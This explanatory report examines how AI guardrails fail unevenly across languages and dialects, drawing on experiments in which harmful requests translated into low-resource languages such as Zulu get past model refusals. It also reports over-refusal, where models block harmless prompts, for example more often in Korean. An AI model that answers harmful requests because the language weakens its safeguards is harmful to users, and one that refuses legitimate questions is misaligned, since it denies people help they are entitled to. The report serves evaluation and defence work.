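# Uneven AI safety guardrails across languages and dialects, and what they mean for release decisions

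## How guardrails work and why language matters to them

AI guardrails are measures that stop a chatbot, or any product built on a similar model, from giving harmful answers. These products use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. After this training alone, an LLM will continue a request for help poisoning someone about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns.

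Both protections depend on examples, most of which are in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in languages with little text online. Researchers have since tested many more models, languages and dialects.

### One harmful request, step by step

When someone types a harmful request into a chat product, the request first goes through an input filter. This is usually a guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe so that the product can block unsafe text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a commercial service in which classification models run alongside the main model and check both the user's prompt and the model's answer.

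A request that clears the input filter reaches the LLM itself, which has been through safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers train the model on requests paired with good responses and on preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. The trained model tends to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its examples. It has no list of forbidden topics to check against, so a harmful request with unusual wording can sometimes get through. A prompt that draws out a harmful answer despite this training is called a jailbreak. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

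*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports counts for such a chain, built around a filter named Jev. In one configuration, the filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a standard English set of harmful requests, before they reached the model. The chain also checks the model's answers, but only for prompts that scored in a middle band at the input, which saves computation. A harmful prompt that scores as clearly harmless therefore escapes both checks, and a filter that handles a language poorly may well produce such scores.

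Layers of protection work best when they fail on different requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers misses one in ten harmful requests and the misses are unrelated. One in a thousand then gets through all three. If a language weakens every layer to the point of missing four in ten, 64 in a thousand get through. The real figure would probably be worse, because a phrase that one layer cannot parse is likely to get past the others too.

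When a harmful answer reaches the user, the answer alone does not show which layer failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, states that it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the product's classifiers or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since a fault in the model needs a different fix from a fault in the classifiers.

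### Where language enters

Uneven guardrails can start with the text that a model first learns from. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the archive with its share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, Chinese has 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. A model that has read little of a language may misunderstand a harmful request in it or, worse, understand it well enough to help. Deng and colleagues argue that models learn many languages in this first stage of training, but that the later safety stage leaves most of those languages unregulated.

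Safety examples are scarcer still. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists the shortage of preference data from native speakers among the main causes of the gap. Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages to some degree, and studies of model internals have begun to trace where the transfer fails.

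Language also matters because an LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that most often occurs side by side in a training corpus, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words in a rarely seen script stay in fragments. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared how many tokens the Chinese model Qwen3 needed for the same texts in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi needed over four times as many. A language's script predicted the number of extra tokens better than the amount of data in the language did.

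Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, found that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 fits 9.3 bytes of Hindi into a token, compared with 1.7 for GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019. Gubler warns against using these figures to rank scripts, since scripts differ in how many bytes a character takes. Mehta and colleagues' comparison largely avoids that problem because it counts tokens for the same content in each language. Neither paper measured refusals, so fragmented text is only a plausible contributor to weak guardrails.

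The filters also have their own training data. Microsoft states that it trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Customers can use the filters in other languages, but Microsoft warns that accuracy and false positives may vary and tells them to run their own tests. Hindi, Arabic and Bengali are not among the eight, nor is any language native to Africa. In response, some groups have built filters for particular regions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, which covers nine Southeast Asian languages, and LionGuard 2, which was built for Singapore. LionGuard 2's developers found that naively translated training data made the filter worse.

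### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can fail by letting harmful content through or by blocking harmless content. A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. When the model itself refuses a harmless request, the error is called over-refusal. In the Jev experiment, 27 harmless prompts went unanswered from XSTest, a test set that includes innocent questions with alarming wording. The filter blocked 24 of them, and the model refused the other three.

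Weaker protection for a group comes with fewer blocked harmless questions only if the filter separates harmful from harmless text equally well for everyone. If it separates them less well in one language, speakers of that language can get more harmful answers and also have more harmless questions blocked. Suppose a filter gives each text a score, the scores of harmful and harmless texts form two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold for blocking lies halfway between their averages. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the filter misses about 2% of harmful texts and flags about 2% of harmless ones. If they are only two standard deviations apart, as could happen in a language the filter handles poorly, both errors rise to about 16%. Moving the threshold would then reduce one error only by increasing the other.

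In another kind of fault, both curves shift down by the same amount, but the threshold stays at the level set using English data. The filter then misses more harmful content and raises fewer false alarms. Setting a new threshold for that language would help, without replacing the filter. Telling these faults apart requires both error rates, and many studies publish only one.

The most common metric is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. Researchers measure it by sending a model the same requests in several languages. They may only translate the prompts, or they may use cultural adaptation, which replaces the institutions, places and customs in them with local ones. The answers are then graded as safe or unsafe by people or by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another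 model's answers.

Responses can be hard to grade. In the Jev experiment, a keyword search counted three refusals of harmless prompts by the unfiltered model, but one was actually a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. A harder case is deflection, an answer that neither refuses nor helps, usually because the model did not understand the request. Deng and colleagues gave irrelevant or incoherent answers a separate label, "invalid". Without such a label, a model that cannot follow Javanese would look safe in that language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measure refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately and subtract one from the other, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

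### Sorting languages by resources

A low-resource language has little digital text to train models on, however many people speak it. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, also reports limited consensus on what qualifies.

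Safety studies often classify languages by their share of Common Crawl. Both Deng and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. The archive stands in for the training data, which developers seldom disclose. Other schemes use more signals. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) group languages for *M-GATE*, a language proficiency test, by combining web share with measures of digital and institutional support and then applying judgement. The table compares their three tiers (1 is the best resourced) with the Common Crawl cut-offs, using their figures for speakers and for page shares in a 2026 crawl.

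| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Tier by the cut-offs | Tier in Burkert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% | high | 1 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | high | 1 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | high | 2 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | medium | 1 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | low | 2 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | low | 2 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | low | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | low | 3 |

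The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has on the web. Tagalog has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but about a quarter as many web pages, largely because the Philippine web is mostly in English. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but it makes up around 0.2% of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026). Deng and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource, though they put its native speakers at 285 million.

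A language's tier can also vary. Indonesian was medium-resource in the 2023 study and is just above the 1% line in the 2026 crawl. Arabic is below that line, but Burkert and colleagues place it in their top tier because every major laboratory does dedicated work on it after the first stage of training. That work may matter more for guardrails than the number of web pages, but the cut-offs do not reflect it. Burkert and colleagues add that automatic language detection probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

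### Dialect, script and code-switching

A tier describes a whole language, but people write in particular varieties of it. A dialect is a variety with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, such as African American English or Egyptian Arabic. Burkert and colleagues place Arabic in the top tier, but that rating refers to Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which differs a good deal from what people speak at home. They left Kurdish out of their test because it has two competing standards and two writing systems.

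Script, the writing system, varies independently of language. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for instance. Software easily confuses script with language. In an example from García Romero's mailing-list thread *Doubt about supported languages in CC* (2023), Common Crawl's detector labels the same text Bosnian when it is in Latin script and Serbian when it is in Cyrillic.

Code-switching means mixing two languages within one message. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the techniques for defeating filters trained mainly on single-language text. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that in much of Africa, it is how people normally communicate. A developer who treated mixed language as a sign of attack would penalise many people for writing as they usually do.

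### The ordinary user and the attacker

Deng and colleagues distinguish between unintentional and intentional cases. In an unintentional case, someone writing in their own language runs into a harmful answer because the guardrail is weak in that language. In an intentional case, someone who wants a harmful answer chooses a language to get past the guardrail, perhaps together with a jailbreak found online.

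Ordinary users face both error rates of the language or dialect they write in, and have little choice about it. How much a weakness matters for them depends on how many they are and what they ask. An attacker can pick the weakest language available and needs only a translation service to write in it. Deng and colleagues model this by counting an attack as successful if any language in a set yields a harmful answer. If each of nine languages failed on 5% of requests, independently of the others, an attacker who tried all nine would succeed on 37%. Actual failures overlap, which lowers the figure, but the attacker's success rate can never be lower than the failure rate of the worst language in the set.

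A language with few speakers can matter a great deal for security even if it adds almost nothing to the number of users at risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests fuller testing for languages chosen by criteria such as number of speakers and the presence of threat actors, but it suggests testing jailbreaks in a wider range of languages because attackers can use any language.

### Who takes a release decision

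A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. A developer can hold a model back, limit access, add a filter for certain languages, or release it and disclose a weakness. Companies that build products on the model then make their own choices about safeguards. Microsoft, for example, turns its filters on by default but lets customers configure them for each deployment, so two products built on the same model can have different safeguards in the same language. Government institutes for AI safety and security contribute mainly by evaluating models, and the Frontier Model Forum sees them as natural partners for tests in local languages.

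A release criterion is a condition that a model must meet before its developer makes it available. One possible criterion is a limit on the rate of unsafe responses. The limit can apply to the average over all languages or to the worst-group result, which is the score of the language or dialect that does worst. The worst-group limit is stricter, and a developer can apply it only with disaggregated results, meaning a separate score for each language or dialect.

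## Experiments with translated prompts

Most of the evidence on uneven guardrails comes from experiments that give a model the same harmful requests in English and in translation, then compare how often it responds unsafely. A difference is meant to reflect the language itself, but it can also come from a translation that garbles the request, or from the grading, since some teams translate the answers back into English before judging them.

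Researchers must also decide how to turn thousands of graded answers into one figure. They can average the rates of unsafe answers across several languages, count a request as unsafe if it gets an unsafe answer in any of them, or look only at requests that the model answered safely in English. These rules can produce very different figures from the same answers.

### The first results, in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 requests in AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled each one by hand as harmful, refused or unclear. They sorted the languages into low-, medium- and high-resource groups of four, according to how much data was available for each. The table gives their results for English and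 nine of the twelve languages.

| Language | Group in the study | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | medium | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | high | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
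| Arabic | high | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Italian | high | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | baseline | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's best-known result is that translating requests into low-resource languages raised the success rate from under 1% to 79%. Yong and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of its four low-resource translations drew a harmful answer. No single language came near 79%, and the average across the four was 35%. The English figure is also based on one attempt per request, while the 79% figure allows four. Under the same any-of-four rule, the success rate was 22% for medium-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones.

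The 79% figure is the right one for an attacker, who can try all four languages and needs only one to work. It is close to the 84% expected if failures in the four languages were independent, so GPT-4 often failed on different requests in different languages. For a person who simply writes in Zulu, the figure is 53%. Later summaries can omit this distinction. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), for example, says that translation into low-resource languages gets past GPT-4's guardrails 79% of the time, but not that this counts success in any one of four languages.

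Even the single-language success rates were high for the time. The most successful English jailbreak prompt in the comparison worked on 56% of requests, only slightly more than plain translation into Zulu, although the jailbreak produced more detailed answers. The rate in Hmong would probably have been higher if GPT-4 had understood the language better, since it refused under 5% of the requests and gave unclear answers to two thirds. The amount of data available in a language did not fully explain the results. On one of 16 topics, child sexual abuse material, safeguards failed as often in the medium-resource languages combined as in the low-resource ones, because of the results in Thai.

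Deng and colleagues released their test set, MultiJail, at about the same time. It has the same requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content in unintentional cases. "Low-resource" covers different languages in the two studies. Yong and colleagues count Bengali as medium-resource, and MultiJail includes none of their four low-resource languages.

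XSafety, a third test set from 2023, covers 14 categories of harm in ten languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the paper that introduced it, tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, and two models whose weights anyone can download, Llama 2 and Vicuna. All four were much less safe outside English, and the worst languages were Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The paper describes all three as very low-resource in the models' training data, though few other studies would describe Japanese that way. Adding a safety instruction cut the unsafe-response rate in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%, so at least in Russian, the models could recognise many of the unsafe requests they were answering.

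### MultiJail on 13 recent models

These results are out of date because developers have replaced every model in them several times. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 recent models in an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS*, Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute's study of English and Korean prompts. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The low-resource rate was about 1.1 times the high-resource rate, down from about three times.

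The gap was close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It was 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, and 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral Large 3 account for nearly all of the average gap. If every model answered the same number of requests, the 13 gaps must add up to about 30 points (13 × 2.3). These two models contribute 26.2 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro contributes another 2.8, so the remaining ten have an average gap of about zero. Some of those ten may have gaps in opposite directions that cancel out, since a model can also be less safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this for 22 of 61 model configurations on MultiJail.

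The appendix puts a group of models that includes Gemini 3 Pro within ±1%, but Gemini 3 Pro's own figure is +2.8 points. The error is small, though it makes the leading models look more uniform than they are.

The other problem is the p-value of 0.24 for the overall gap. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The replication collected 81,900 responses, 630 for each model in each of ten languages. With three low-resource and three high-resource languages, as in the original study, each group has about 24,600 responses. If these were all independent, chance would typically move the difference between the groups by about 0.4 points. A gap of 2.3 points is six times that, so its p-value would be far below one in a million.

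A value of 0.24 is plausible if the test treated each model as a single observation, or otherwise accounted for the similarity between answers from the same model. The test would then assess whether another batch of 13 models would show a gap on average, which is uncertain because most of the gaps are near zero and two are large. It gives no reason to doubt those two gaps. Each model gave 1,890 responses per group, so chance would typically move a model's gap by 1.6 points at most, or somewhat more if repeated answers to the same request were nearly identical. The two large gaps, 8.8 and 17.4 points, are well beyond that.

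### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026) reports bleaker results from a much broader experiment, which tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The headline metric is the percentage of a model's safely answered English requests that drew an unsafe answer after translation. Its mean ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

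Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual testing (Welo Data, 2026). The company's earlier article, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of languages and ten models. The company took prompts from public sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and translated them with commercial software. Human reviewers checked translations, partly by sampling, and an automated grader judged more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 for each model in each language.

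The article compares plain unsafe-response rates, and its differences look smaller. From English to the low-resource languages, the rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected models, by about 15 points in some others, and by six to nine in others still. It rose by less than six points in a last group of models, which gave many unsafe answers in every language. If both publications use the same answers, even the models in that last group have a conditional rate of at least 21.9%.

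### What happens when only safe English answers count

A model can have a small gap and a large conditional rate because of how the metric selects requests. For example, suppose a hypothetical model is equally safe in Swahili and English and receives 100 harmful requests. It always refuses 50 of them. The other 50 are borderline, and it answers each with a probability of 40% in either language.

| | Always refused | Borderline | Total |
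|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmful answer in English | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful answer in Swahili | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Safe answer in English | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Safe in English, harmful in Swahili | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The unsafe-response rate is 20% in both English and Swahili. But of the 80 requests that the model answered safely in English, 12 got a harmful answer in Swahili, so the conditional rate is 15%. This rate leaves out another 12 requests that got a harmful answer in English and a safe one in Swahili. Sending the model a reworded English version of each request would also give a conditional rate of 15%, so only the excess over 15% would be due to the language.

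Let *e* be the unsafe-response rate in English, *t* the rate in translation and *b* the share of all requests that draw a harmful answer in both. The conditional rate, which is the share of requests answered safely in English that draw a harmful answer in translation, is then (*t* − *b*) / (1 − *e*). When there is no language gap, *t* equals *e*, but the conditional rate is still above zero unless *b* also equals *e*. That would require exactly the same requests to draw harmful answers in both languages, which is unlikely for any real model with borderline cases.

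The conditional rate is still useful because it estimates how often translation would succeed where the English request had failed. A plain unsafe-response rate also includes requests that already succeed in English, which an attacker has no need to translate. However, the conditional rate does not show whether a second attempt in English would have worked just as well.

The choice of requests also affects comparisons between models. Migone applied the condition in three ways, all of which estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. For example, suppose 60 of 100 requests are blatant and 40 are subtle. In English, model A refuses all of them, while model B refuses only the blatant ones.

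| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 60 blatant, 40 subtle | 60 blatant |
| Of these, harmful after translation | 6 blatant, 20 subtle | 12 blatant |
| Rate on the requests that this model refused | 26% | 20% |
| Rate on the requests that both models refused | 10% | 20% |

Model B scores better when each model is tested only on the requests it refused in English, because this leaves out the subtle requests that B failed to refuse. On the requests that both models refused in English, model A does twice as well. These may not be the selection rules that Migone compared, but they show that a model can score better by being unsafe in English. Anyone choosing between models would do better to look first at refusal rates for the full set of requests in each language.

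Selection is more of a problem in the company's follow-up, a public leaderboard of nine models in 51 languages. Welo Data chose its 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and gave priority to the low-resource languages with the largest gaps. All nine models were less safe outside English. The leaderboard may therefore be useful for finding weak spots, but it will tend to exaggerate the usual gap. The same page reports unsafe-response rates four to five times the English level "across the models tested", but the 2025 article reports that multiple only for some cases within the two categories of harm that models handled best in English.

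### Which recent models have a gap

Other tests from 2026 broadly agree with the replication of MultiJail. The strongest closed models, available only through their developers' services, have little or no measurable gap in safety between languages, while many open or smaller models have a clear one.

The newest closed models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark from July, tested each model on 2,680 prompts across four languages, including 670 in English. Because the total includes English, the published differences are a quarter smaller than the differences between English and the other three languages. The last column of the table removes English from the total. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

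| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

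A perfect score in every language is good news, but the prompts were too easy to reveal differences that harder ones might. Both companies have since released newer flagship models, and these scores may not apply to them. A small gap between languages can also go with very poor safety. Mistral Large, in the bottom row, scores only 0.04 lower outside English, but its English score is already very low.

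Llama 3.1-8B has done badly in several independent tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave it 75 requests from HarmBench, another English set of harmful requests. The model answered none unsafely in English, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 requests in English, a true unsafe rate of up to about 4% could still have produced no unsafe answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) also found that the model refused significantly fewer unsafe prompts in nine of 11 other languages than in English.

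The HarmBench experiment began with 100 requests, but its analysis leaves out 25 about copyrighted text. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so including those requests would have made English look less safe only because the model writes it better. The paper also notes that 9.3% is well below the 79% of 2023. The fairer comparison is with the 35% average across Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages, though the languages, requests and model all differ.

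*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested several open models in 59 languages and found that translation affected them differently. Olmo's unsafe-response rate rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. The problem also occurs in languages with plenty of data. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), most models had a slightly higher unsafe-response rate in Chinese than in English.

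### Which languages, and which requests

The effect of translating a prompt can differ between models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini had the largest gap in Yoruba, with an unsafe-response rate of 41%, compared with 18% in English. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each had a 15-point gap in Pidgin. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in both languages than in English, although the paper warns that such a result counts as safety only if the model understood the request.

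Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, so models probably understand it better than Yoruba. This may be why Pidgin was a problem for two fairly capable models, though the comparison does not test that explanation.

Across Migone's 78 languages, the risk of an unsafe answer is concentrated in certain language families, which are broadly the same for every model. Welo Data's article puts the odds of an unsafe answer 60–90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families, both African, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 25% of answers in those Indo-European languages were unsafe, 35% to 39% would be unsafe in the African families. Word order made no meaningful difference.

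Part of this pattern may come from the translation software. Migone found that the shared ordering of the families is associated with how often translation fails, so a family could rank badly because its prompts or answers were garbled. The models also differ in how the risk is spread across families. Those differences remained after every control in the paper, so they are better evidence of a problem in the models themselves.

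The wording of a prompt can reverse the effect of translating it. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues used elaborate jailbreak prompts that experts had refined on American models. After translation into Korean, the prompts without local references drew less harmful content from 12 of 14 models, with an average fall of about 10 points on a 100-point harm scale. The researchers then cut each prompt down to a direct request of one or two sentences, in the style of AdvBench and MultiJail. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points.

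Lee and colleagues suggest that the elaborate prompts worked partly because of their English phrasing and lost that advantage when translated. If so, an experiment that translates English jailbreaks can make another language look safer than it is. Responses to the direct requests suggest that the closed models really are more cautious in Korean. Part of that caution is indiscriminate, since models also refused the harmless counterparts of the jailbreak prompts more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often.

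### How much the choice of metric explains

The choice between a plain and a conditional rate makes little difference when a model is nearly always safe in English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of the English requests in 2023, so leaving those requests out would change the Zulu figure of 53% by less than a percentage point.

The choice matters much more when English rates are higher, and it narrows the apparent difference between the two large experiments of 2026. Suppose a single model had the average rates from the MultiJail replication, 22.2% in the better-resourced language and 24.5% in the other. By the formula above, its conditional rate could range from 3%, if every request that succeeded in the better-resourced language also succeeded in the other, to 31%, if none did. A gap of only 2.3 points is therefore compatible with a conditional rate of 21.9%, the figure for Migone's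 best model.

A model with no language gap could reach 44.4%, the top of Migone's range, only if it gave harmful answers to at least 31% of the English requests. Some of the ten models may do so, since Welo Data reports a group with high rates everywhere. But the selection of requests doesn't affect the plain rates in the company's article, which rose by 15 points or more in several models. Some of the models therefore have a substantial gap under either metric.

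The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models and languages. Welo Data published its results in December 2025, so if Migone's paper uses the same answers, its models are at least a year old. The paper also covers 78 languages, far more than the three in MultiJail's low-resource group (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have near-zero gaps in those three, but the results don't show how either model would do in Hmong or Guarani.

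## Experiments with locally written prompts

A translated prompt keeps the setting of its English original. Even a prompt translated well into Yoruba may be about an American institution that few Yoruba speakers deal with. Such prompts test whether a model recognises a familiar harm in another language, but they leave out harms that arise locally. Some researchers have therefore written prompts about local places, institutions and disputes, either by adapting an English test set or by starting from scratch.

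Some local harms have no English counterpart. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean test that pairs text with images, gives the example of a model that falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a 1980 revolt against military rule. Translating English questions about bombs and drugs would not reveal this failure. Adapting an English test set does not fully solve the problem either. When Kim, An and colleagues adapted one, only 8–10% of its items had any cultural content to replace.

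Other harms exist everywhere but take a local form. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, point out that burning a flag is protected speech in some countries and a crime in others. Fraud also varies by place, with rental scams in Korea and scams run through religious channels in parts of Africa. Phrasing matters too, since a native speaker would rarely word a request the way a translator does.

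### Seven African languages

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, compared four kinds of prompt in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yoruba:

- **Translated:** 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English set, with their Western setting intact.
- **Adapted:** the same 100 requests, moved to African settings and then translated.
- **Locally authored:** 343 new requests by data collectors in Nigeria, who had not seen JailbreakBench.
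- **Code-switched:** the locally authored requests, rewritten as a mixture of English and the African language.

The locally authored prompts were first written in English and then machine-translated. Native speakers corrected the translations and changed names and institutions to suit each language, so a Nigerian city might become a Kenyan one in Swahili. The team also dropped any prompt that GPT-5.2 refused too easily. This makes the set harder by design, so its higher unsafe-response rates are not due to local content alone.

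An LLM judge labelled each answer "jailbroken" if it complied with the harmful request, and otherwise "refused" or "deflected". The table shows results for seven of the 16 models when they received the prompts with no jailbreak technique added. Each figure is an average over the translated, adapted and locally authored sets. The figure before the arrow is for English, and the figure after it is the average for six African languages, excluding isiXhosa.

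| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% → 38.1% | 56.3% → 17.8% | 3.8% → 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 79.9% | 8.4% → 12.6% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% → 9.0% | 72.1% → 78.7% | 4.8% → 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
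| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% → 18.5% | 83.0% → 61.1% | 5.6% → 20.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |

Language affected GPT-3.5's responses, even though its unsafe rate barely changed. The model refused less than a third as often and misunderstood nearly half the requests. Among the answers that were not deflections, the harmful share rose from 41% to 68%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a much plainer problem, since its unsafe rate more than doubled. GPT-5.2 got slightly worse and still refused most requests. Grok-4 went the other way, with an unsafe rate 14 points lower in the African languages. About half of that fall went to extra refusals and half to extra deflections, so only part of it looks like greater caution. (Grok-4's results are incomplete because its developer retired the model during the study.)

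The unsafe rate rose in 10 of the 16 models and fell in 6, while deflection rose in 15. The most consistent effect of the African languages was therefore to replace refusals with answers that did not address the prompt.

Akinode and colleagues also sent harmless prompts, and these too drew more deflections in the African languages (about 28%, averaged over eight models) than in English (13%). This points to poor comprehension rather than polite avoidance of harmful requests. The evidence is not conclusive, because the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones closely enough that the models refused nearly half of them even in English.

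The unsafe rate can be misleading when comparing languages. Native speakers labelled answers from five models to the same 50 harmful prompts. They judged 21.6% of the Amharic answers harmful and 29.2% of the Swahili ones, which makes Amharic look safer. But the models refused 61.6% of the requests in Swahili and only 15.2% in Amharic, where 63.2% of the answers were deflections. Hausa had about as few deflections as Swahili but the highest unsafe rate of the six languages, 47.6%, so the models evidently understood Hausa well enough to help with harmful requests.

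The native speakers' labels are the better guide here, since the LLM judge agreed with them on only 65% of answers.

If a model avoids harmful answers only because it misunderstands a language, that protection may disappear when the developer improves its grasp of the language. On the locally written prompts in Amharic, deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with Grok-4.3. Refusals made up for most of the drop, rising from 36.7% to 54.2%, but harmful answers also rose, from 13.1% to 18.4%. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, however, both deflections and harmful answers in Amharic fell.

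How a study counts deflections can even determine whether it finds a language effect. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), another test based on MultiJail, found no significant link between language and harmful output when it grouped unrelated answers with harmless ones.

### Mixing two languages

Some earlier work found that code-switching weakened safeguards. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes a study in which Yoo and colleagues built mixed-language prompts from parallel translations and reported a higher attack success rate.

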